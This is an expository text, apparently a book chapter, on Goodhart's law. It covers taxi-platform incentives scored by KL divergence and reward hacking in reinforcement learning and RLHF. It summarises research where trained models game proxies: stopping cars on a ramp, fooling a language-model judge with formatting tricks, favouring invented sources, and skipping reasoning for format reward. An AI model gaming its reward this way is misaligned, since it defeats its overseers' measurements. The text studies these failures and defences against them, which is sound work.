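Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest value. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

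One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person values the sum of all four. No attribute can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

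For a taxi platform, drivers' earnings can be the missing attribute. In the original two-zone model of the section on model errors, everyone earns $25 an hour without payments. At the target of 50 drivers in each zone, they would earn $30 in zone 1 and $20 in zone 2 before payments. Suppose drivers quit if they earn less than $15. The platform can reach the target in several ways:

| Payments per driver per hour | Each driver earns | Platform's balance per hour | KL |
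|---|---|---|---|
| $10 bonus in zone 2 | $30 | −$500 | 0 |
| $5 toll in zone 1, $5 bonus in zone 2 | $25 | $0 | 0 |
| $10 toll in zone 1 | $20 | +$500 | 0 |
| $15 toll in zone 1, $5 toll in zone 2 | $15 | +$1,000 | 0 |

A designer who looks only at KL has no reason to prefer any of these schemes. The theorem doesn't apply, because the score is already perfect and taking more money from drivers can't improve it. Adding the platform's spending to the objective is sensible for other reasons, but it makes every extra dollar of tolls an improvement. The designer then chooses the last scheme, and drivers' earnings fall to the lowest level at which they will still work, as the theorem predicts.

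Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot does no such harm if it holds the omitted attributes constant. The second scheme holds drivers' earnings constant at no cost to the platform. However, the designer has to know which attributes to protect.

A stronger theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. It requires that any large enough change to the world be either impossible or extremely bad, and that some omitted attribute be able to fall far enough. Neth objects that these conditions rule out any aim with a worst possible outcome. For a taxi service, the worst outcome is that nobody gets a ride. Drivers' earnings also can't fall below $15, because the drivers would leave.

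Neth proposes a more modest condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than before. Whether the tolls meet this condition depends on whose aims we consider. A platform that cares only about riders may prefer a perfect match with drivers earning $15 over a divergence of 0.13 with drivers earning $25. A city that also values drivers' incomes could reasonably disagree.

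### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

Economists had studied a related problem thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who divides attention among several tasks. The employer sees noisy measures of performance and pays a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit measured. The employee dislikes risk, and the burden of the work on the employee depends only on the total attention it takes. Higher pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others.

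Holmström and Milgrom (1991) show that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even if the employer has a good measure of one task and the employee responds strongly to pay. More generally, the harder it is to measure a task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for the employee's attention. One of their examples is paying teachers for their pupils' test scores, which critics argue would lead teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

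A platform knows a taxi's location to within a few metres, but much less about how carefully the driver drives or how patiently he waits for a slow passenger. In the model of Mguni and colleagues, agents choose only their positions, so a large location bonus can't distract them from anything else. It can distract real drivers, which is a reason to keep such bonuses modest even when the platform could afford more. But the case for a flat wage is weaker for taxi drivers than for teachers, because fares already reward drivers for completing rides.

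Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. For example, a bike-sharing operator could pay riders for each bike they move and employ salaried mechanics to check the brakes.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. They prove that an optimised agent puts too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. The loss from this distortion can be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the value of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the real aim, it spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality, but the total value is only 5% below the best possible. If it gives all its weight to the evaluation,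 the loss is 29%. A designer therefore can't tell from such a proof alone whether the distortion is worth worrying about.

### When a better match lowers the aim

A proxy can also mislead long before anyone has optimised it fully. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their first example is a robot that cleans three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

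This robot has only eight options. Skalse and colleagues show that safe proxies are much rarer if an agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's total reward is a linear function of its visit counts, which record how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some direction always raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help, because these still leave room to move in every direction.

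Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for finite lists of policies, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that isn't constant either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. A platform choosing from a short menu of bonus schemes has a finite list, but the theorem only guarantees that some safe proxy exists, and the one the platform uses may not be safe.

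KL divergence is not linear in the shares of taxis, so the first theorem doesn't cover it. A short argument does. Suppose the real aim is linear, with a taxi in zone i worth v_i, so that

V(P) = Σ v_i P_i.

Suppose also that the platform can reach a distribution P with a higher V than the target Q, and that KL(P||Q) is finite. Now move the taxis along the straight line from P to Q, so that after a fraction t of the way the distribution is

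P_t = (1 − t)P + tQ.

Because V is linear, it falls steadily from V(P) to V(Q). KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence of a mixture is never more than the same mixture of the divergences. Since KL(Q||Q) is zero,

KL(P_t||Q) ≤ (1 − t) KL(P||Q).

The same inequality applies from any point along the line, so every step lowers the divergence and improves the score, even though it makes the result worse by the intended aim.

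For example, suppose a taxi in the four-zone city is worth $12 an hour in zone 1, $10 in zone 2, $8 in zone 3 and $6 in zone 4. Without bonuses, the 100 taxis are worth a total of $1,070 an hour. This total falls to $1,035 halfway to the target and $1,000 at the target, while the divergence falls from 0.071 to 0.017 and then to zero.

The only way to rule out such a path is to choose a target at least as good as every other distribution the platform can reach. If the aim is linear, the platform can reach any distribution, and the target puts taxis in every zone, then the target can be this good only if a taxi is worth the same in every zone.

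But a linear aim makes little sense for taxis, because with the values above, the best plan would be to send all 100 to zone 1. Each extra taxi in a zone helps riders less than the last, so the aim is more likely to be concave. The argument still holds if P is the best distribution for a concave aim, because such an aim can't rise along a line that starts at its highest point. For example, moving from the allocation that the two-thirds law recommends to one that matches demand improves KL but lengthens pickups.

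If the target distribution maximises a concave objective, moving in a straight line towards it never lowers that objective. But KL divergence can still wrongly rank distributions that don't match the target, as when KL(P||Q) favoured the scheme that abandons zone 4.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true rewards are nearly equal. In the earlier example of taxis worth up to $20 an hour, a KL of at most 0.02 kept the average value per taxi within $2 of its value at the target, so choosing the worse of two such distributions costs at most $4 per taxi. The possible loss shrinks as both distributions approach the target, which is reassuring if the target itself is good.

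### An aim that rises and then falls

A proxy is hackable if some change could improve it while hurting the aim, but an optimiser may never make that change. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the path the optimiser takes. The paper treats each policy's visit counts as a point in space. The possible points form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and each reward function is a direction through it. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how badly the proxy is misspecified.

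An invented example shows how the true value can rise and then fall as a platform optimizes a proxy. The platform has four units of effort to divide between x and y. The true value is x + 3y, but the proxy is 3x + y. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase x three times as fast as y. This also raises the true value, until the platform runs out of effort at x = 3 and y = 1, where the proxy is 10 and the true value is 6. The platform can still raise the proxy by shifting effort from y to x. At x = 4 and y = 0, the proxy reaches 12, but the true value falls to 4.

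The true reward starts to fall when the platform, while optimising a proxy, reaches a limit and has to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues explain that each new limit the optimiser meets brings another risk of a fall. The risk is lower when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is small.

To find out how common such falls are, they ran simulations in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of random reward functions and created proxies by blending the two in different proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased, so the pattern doesn't require a specially constructed example. But this percentage isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because people don't choose proxies by blending random reward functions.

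Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early. The designer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its initial rate. In the example, the angle is 53°, so the threshold is 80% of the initial rate. Once effort runs out, the gain drops to 45%, so the platform stops at x = 3 and y = 1.

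In the simulations, this rule prevented every fall. But it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle might fall. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the estimate.

A designer who minimises KL can see the same rise and fall without reaching any limit. In the two-zone city with a faulty forecast, bonuses reduce the number of drivers in zone 1 from 65 to 50, although waits are shortest with 60. Waits therefore get shorter as the first five drivers leave zone 1 and longer as the next ten leave, but the divergence falls throughout.

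Stopping early would help here, but Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't apply directly. KL flattens out near every target, including a correct one, so slower improvement doesn't indicate a problem. Bayesian optimisation also jumps between bonus schemes rather than following a path that the designer could interrupt.

The designer could instead apply the same caution to the distribution. If the platform knows only that the best number of drivers in zone 1 is between 40 and 60, it can stop at 60, because any further move might do harm. This takes a bonus of $2 an hour instead of $6 and costs $80 an hour instead of $300. Caution has a drawback here too, because if waits were actually shortest with 45 drivers in zone 1, stopping at 60 would miss most of the improvement.

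### Heavy tails and a score that can't exceed zero

Another group of results concerns the size of a proxy's errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to the goal among options whose proxy score is higher and higher. They define four outcomes, which describe how much damage optimisation does and not, like the four mechanisms of Manheim and Garrabrant, what causes it:

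| Outcome | What happens as the proxy approaches its limit |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The expected goal reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it |
| Benign | The expected goal reaches its maximum, but the correlation falls to zero |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the outcome is benign. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. For each extra point of proxy score, the goal rises on average by

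(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With equal variances and no covariance this is one half, as for the fifty bonus schedules in the first section. The condition that the goal varies more is important. If the goal's variance is 1, the other variance is 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so each extra point of score goes with a loss of a quarter of a point on the goal. A negative covariance is plausible whenever the tricks that inflate a score use up resources that the goal needs.

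A heavy-tailed discrepancy, for which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, can do more damage because the highest scores then come mostly from huge discrepancies. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal and the goal itself has a light tail, the result is weak Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of strong Goodhart, in which large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is small. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter. Surprisingly, with a somewhat lighter tail it falls to an eighth. The damage therefore depends on how the discrepancy is related to the goal as well as on the tail.

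Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can tell in advance how the tail of the discrepancy compares with that of the goal. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, though they acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions.

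For a taxi platform, the argument about tails mostly fails because the score has no extreme high values. If the score is −KL(P||Q), it ranges from −2.30, with all the taxis in zone 4, to zero. Maximising it leads to a single distribution, the target. If the real aim depends only on the shares of taxis and changes smoothly with them, its expected value approaches its value at the target, however heavy the tails are further away. The outcome is weak Goodhart if the target is mediocre, and strong Goodhart only if the target is the worst possible distribution. The platform can also test the target for a few weeks and measure the waits, whereas nobody can inspect the end point of optimising an unbounded score.

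However, a limit on the score doesn't limit the damage when the aim depends on more than shares. For example, the tolls that sent half the drivers home also brought the divergence to zero.

### A controller that kept cars off the motorway

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used simulations to test how proxies fail. In one simulation, cars merged onto a motorway from a ramp. A neural network controlled some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the others. The real aim was short journeys with little acceleration. In one version, the proxy replaced journey time with average speed.

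Small networks learned to slow the motorway traffic slightly and let the cars on the ramp merge. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because there were many more cars on the motorway, and they no longer had to slow down. But the average journey took longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

Both can happen in an invented example with 20 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp, each with 5 km to go. If the car on the ramp merges, everyone drives at 50 km/h and arrives in 6 minutes. If it stops, the others drive at 60 km/h and arrive in 5 minutes, and the average speed rises from 50 to 57 km/h. But if the stopped car takes an hour to arrive, the average journey lengthens from 6 to 7.6 minutes. The stopped car has little effect on average speed, much as an empty zone has little effect on KL(P||Q).

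Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in four environments. Five led to a low true reward, and in four of these, behaviour changed abruptly as the network grew. The networks are tiny by current standards and controlled cars directly, so the experiment doesn't show how paid drivers would respond. It is more relevant to the designer's search for payments, because a designer who tries a few bonuses may find only harmless ways to improve the score, but may find a harmful one after a longer search.

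In the ramp experiment, the proxy and the aim were negatively correlated, so checking the correlation would have given a warning. The correlation was positive in most of the other cases, and some of those proxies failed anyway.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a statistical distance could detect problematic networks. They compared each network's actions with those of a trusted one, using measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In the ramp experiment, seven of the 23 networks were problematic. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked a problematic network above an acceptable one 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the range of the Hellinger distance over a run did so 71% of the time. Every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

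*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reuses this traffic simulation and compares the network's behaviour with that of human drivers, who hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Average speed may be a good guide to journey times in ordinary traffic, but the network created a situation in which that link no longer held. The paper's remedy is to penalise behaviour that is rare under a reference policy, here human driving. (Such penalties belong with the use of KL in training language models.)

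The reference policy also provides a less demanding test than the one Skalse and colleagues use. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this approach, counts a policy as reward hacking if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly applies the definition of Skalse and colleagues to just two policies, an optimised one and a reference.

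For a taxi platform, the natural reference is the distribution without payments. In the four-zone city, bonuses that match demand do better than this reference because they shorten the average pickup. In the two-zone city with the faulty forecast, the bonuses leave the city further from the best split than no bonuses would, so they do worse if waits depend on that distance.

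## KL divergence as a penalty in training language models

*Correlated Proxies* proposes fixing the blocked ramp by penalising behaviour that is rare under a reference policy, and this kind of penalty is already common in training language models. A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. To get more helpful responses, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want, and with enough training the language model can end up writing nonsense that scores well.

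To limit this, developers charge the model for moving away from where it started. They maximise

E[r] − β KL(π||π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, r is the reward model's score, and β is the amount of reward that must come with each extra nat of divergence.

### Three uses of one formula

In RLHF, KL is a penalty. The second distribution is the starting model's, so a KL of zero means that training has changed nothing. Researchers also use KL from the starting model to gauge how much optimisation has taken place, without trying to make it large or small. The taxi firm of Mguni and colleagues instead uses KL as its objective, with the target as the second distribution, so a KL of zero means that the designer has reached the target. A KL of 2 nats would be a very poor result for the taxi firm, but for a language model it may only mean that training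 has had some effect.

The penalty puts the new distribution first in the KL divergence, as the taxi firm does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this order the most common choice. With this order, a language model can drop some answers for a small penalty, just as the taxi firm can empty a small zone. If those answers used to make up 1% of the model's output, the penalty is about 0.01 nats.

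### The target inside the penalty

The first two uses are closer than they look. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a trainer who maximises the penalised reward is also matching a target distribution,

π* = π₀ exp(r/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this into the trainer's objective gives

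E[r] − β KL(π||π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, so the left side is highest when KL(π||π*) is zero. Korbak and colleagues prove the case β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that includes β. The target has the same form as the taxi shares under a budget, with reward in place of negative cost.

Korbak and colleagues point out that this separates two ways to fail. The trainer can choose a target that doesn't express what people want, or can fail to reach the target. KL(π||π*) measures only the second failure. They also give a reason for the penalty that is unrelated to Goodhart's law. Without the penalty, the optimal policy is to always give the single highest-scoring response, which would be undesirable even if the scores were perfect.

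### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a history question, and the model has three possible responses: the correct answer, an admission that it doesn't know, and a wrong answer with an invented source. Only the correct answer is useful. The reward model gives the correct answer 1 point, the admission 0, and the wrong answer 2, because its invented source makes it look well researched. The table shows the target distribution for several values of β.

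| β | Correct | Doesn't know | Invented source | Average score | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 51.6% | 43.7% | 4.7% | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 20.0% | 15.8% | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 34.9% | 1.5% | 63.6% | 1.62 | 2.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 2.00 | 4.59 |

In every row below the first, the model matches its target exactly, so KL(π||π*) is zero. This includes both β = 0.1, where the model nearly always invents a source, and β = 0.5, where it usually answers correctly. A trainer who sees only the average score has no reason to stop at 0.5.

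*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, shows that the odds between two outputs under π* equal their odds under the starting model multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). Here the odds of an invented source against a correct answer are exp(1/β)/30, so the invented source becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below 0.29. Above that value, the starting model's 30-to-1 odds in favor of the correct answer outweigh the reward model's mistake.

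At the penalised optimum, two answers that get the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, their share of all accepted answers therefore stays the same as in the starting model. This can be a disadvantage. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty made these wrong answers rarer, and accuracy reached 97.8%. With β = 0.3, the wrong answers kept their original share, and accuracy was 82.1%.

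### KL as a gauge

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is to generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes in a post on Goodhart's law how to measure the amount of optimisation this applies. If u is a response's percentile in the reward model's ranking and there are no ties, the best of n responses has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this density is the KL from the starting model:

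KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Sampling 4 responses and keeping the best gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the starting model. The divergence rises to 3.2 nats for the best of 64 and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

The formula doesn't contain the reward. Choosing the alphabetically first of 64 responses would also produce a KL of 3.2 nats, but it wouldn't make the responses more useful. KL therefore measures how much selection occurred, and the designer needs other evidence to know what the selection achieved.

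Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, collected such evidence. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones and followed the large model's "gold" score. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

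d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started once the KL is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally reached higher gold scores.

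*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimization also occurs in methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, and that the second formula fits these methods too.

KL divergence is a useful measure of how much a model has been optimized only within a single optimization method. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues point out that a change unrelated to the reward can raise KL without affecting the proxy or gold-standard score. Conversely, a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL.

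In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. found that at any given KL, the gold score, which stood in for human judgment, was about the same with a KL penalty as without one, so the penalty did little more than stop training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a small KL sometimes gives no protection at all. Like Majka and El-Mhamdi, they treat the proxy score as true value plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL. The construction has three steps:

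1. Choose a very high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain.
3. Scale down the probability of every other response to make room.

A fraction c/t of responses now score above t, so the average score rises by roughly c or more. If the starting model exceeded t with probability q, the KL divergence is about (c/t) log(c/(tq)). How fast q falls as t grows determines whether the KL divergence shrinks.

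The table compares a heavy tail, where q = 1/t³, with a light one, where q = e⁻ᵗ. In both cases c is 10.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Heavy tail: gain in score | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: gain in score | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case with the higher threshold, training leaves the model's behavior unchanged 99.999% of the time, so someone who read a few thousand responses would probably notice nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average of any light-tailed quantity. If true value has a light tail, its average therefore barely changes, and the whole gain in score is error.

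The outcome is much better when errors have light tails and are independent of true value. The target distribution multiplies each response's probability by exp(true value/β) and by exp(error/β), and because of independence, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true value. If true value and error are both normally distributed with variance 1, the average true value rises by 1/β, so halving β doubles the gain.

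Kwa and colleagues don't show that training would find the bad policies, which are only one family of high-scoring ones. Another objection was made to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog version of the argument. The model would normally have to produce some of the extreme responses during training to learn such a policy, and developers could spot their unusually high scores. The reply was that future training methods may be harder to inspect. The post suggests that developers could block the construction by capping the reward or by capping how many times likelier training can make any response. In the first row of the table, the heavy-tailed policy makes the highest-scoring responses 10 million times likelier.

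### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails, using two open models with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words) with each model, and 16,000 texts by a chat model with the larger one. The distributions of scores mostly looked like bell curves. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a chat model's output.

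Sampling rarely produces extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary responses. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.019. The paper gives this increase as 0.026, which doesn't follow from its own figures. With the same KL divergence, a developer could choose the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses.

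This is good evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models, although a stronger search might find higher scores. However, Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that responses the reward model greatly overrates tend to be bad. In the history question, for example, scores never exceed 2, so there is no heavy tail, but optimisation still ruins the model because the overrated answer is worthless.

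### Penalising visits instead of actions

KL penalties usually compare the probabilities of actions in each state. *Correlated Proxies* recommends comparing the policies' visit counts, also called occupancy measures. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for a model that makes a long series of choices, such as one that controls traffic or a patient's insulin. In the paper's insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step takes almost normal actions, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

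The paper also replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of P/Q under P, minus one. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the starting policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

with each gain in standard deviations under the starting policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have improved by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer guarantees any improvement.

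Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio P/Q, while KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared reacts much more strongly to responses that used to be very rare. Between the two rows of the heavy-tailed example, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, but chi-squared rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. If the error has finite variance, a small chi-squared divergence keeps any rise in the average error small.

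The table shows the median true reward over five runs in each of five simulations, using the best setting of each penalty. Higher is better.

| Simulation | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
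| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Both penalties prevent the disasters in the third column. The choice between them matters most for insulin, where KL on actions did no better than the starting policy. For the chatbot, the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. (The researchers didn't train a chatbot on its "true" reward, a larger reward model, because they found the chatbot could exploit that model too.) The results also somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, since a developer who can't measure the true reward can't easily find the best setting.

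In the pandemic simulation, no penalty worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the general difficulty that, if the starting policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the trained policy poor, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

### Recent evidence for and against the penalty

The strongest recent result in favour of KL penalties comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using another language model as the judge. The model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, and rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and formatting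 tags.

When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. This makes sense because a reliable checker leaves less for the penalty to prevent, while the penalty still limits what the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues had more success with a different penalty, which favours policies whose reward doesn't change sharply with small changes to the model. It reached 67.8% with the language-model judge.

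The clearest negative result is from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that scored responses without reasoning first, and used a stronger model to check the results. Reward hacking was similar with no penalty and with each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. A larger weight might have worked, but it would have kept the model closer to its starting point.

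Some developers also keep a KL penalty to prevent training from collapsing. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without one and that a coefficient of β = 0.0001 was enough. A penalty this small can hardly hold the model near its starting point, so it probably works by steadying the training. The same paper describes a model that earned its reward for correct formatting while leaving out the reasoning that the format was for.

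A policy can have a large KL divergence from the starting model without reward hacking. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give cautious scores, then optimises against it with no KL penalty. The resulting policy is far from the starting model but performs well. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't improve the proxy. That description fits most of these results. The penalty is worth having when the proxy is easy to exploit and the starting model is decent, but choosing its strength requires measurements of the real aim.

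### Language models and drivers

A trainer adjusts the parameters of one policy directly. The responses have no interests, so the trainer doesn't have to pay them, predict an equilibrium or worry that they will create a problem to get paid for solving it. A taxi platform can only change what drivers earn and then see where they go. The trainer can usually get close to the target π*, though it may be a bad target, whereas the platform may have no set of bonuses that produces the distribution it wants.

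A platform could still add a penalty to its own objective for moving far from the distribution without bonuses. In the four-zone city, the distribution that matches demand is 0.081 nats from the one without bonuses. The penalty would keep the platform near the conditions in which it observed that a good match went with short waits, so it could help against extremal effects.

A KL penalty on the taxi platform would do less against adversarial failures. The language model's penalty compares the probabilities of complete responses, so any new trick that becomes common in them adds to the KL. The taxi platform's KL compares only the share of cars in each zone, so the penalty is the same whether the ten drivers in zone 4 serve riders or decline every request.

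The starting distribution is also harder to know in incentive design than in model training. A trainer can save π₀ and compare any response with it years later. Once a ride-hailing platform has paid bonuses for a few months, drivers have changed their hours and riders their habits, so the platform can only estimate where the cars would be without the payments.

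## Objectives and payments that narrow the gap

A designer can improve the objective itself instead of penalising moves away from the old distribution. The most direct way is to score bonus schemes by completed rides, waiting times or profit rather than how well the cars match demand.

### Optimising the outcome

Xu and colleagues use profit as the objective for their surge maps, and they count drivers who come online for a bonus as well as those who change zones. Drivers who would have found a rider in the zone anyway also collect the bonus, so raising it increases profit only if the extra rides are worth more than these payments. KL divergence can't be used for this comparison because it doesn't include the value of rides or the amount paid in bonuses.

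The platform can also use profit to decide when to stop spending on bonuses. In simulations with half as many cars as requests, each of the first 300 units of bonus budget raised profit, net of bonuses, by about 8.5 units. When the budget rose from 1,000 to 1,200, each extra unit added only 0.85. The share of requests that got a car rose from 46% without bonuses to 64% with the largest budget.

The method relies on a model of drivers' choices, which may be wrong. Xu and colleagues added random errors of up to 50% to six of the model's coefficients. In the worst-affected setting, this reduced profit by 3.3% on average and 7.6% at most. This suggests the method tolerates errors in the coefficients, but the test didn't change the model's form, so it doesn't cover drivers who coordinate or decline rides.

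Riders' waits affect this profit only through the assumed value of a ride. In the New York simulations, this value is 25 units if the driver is already with the rider, and it falls towards 15 as the pickup gets longer.

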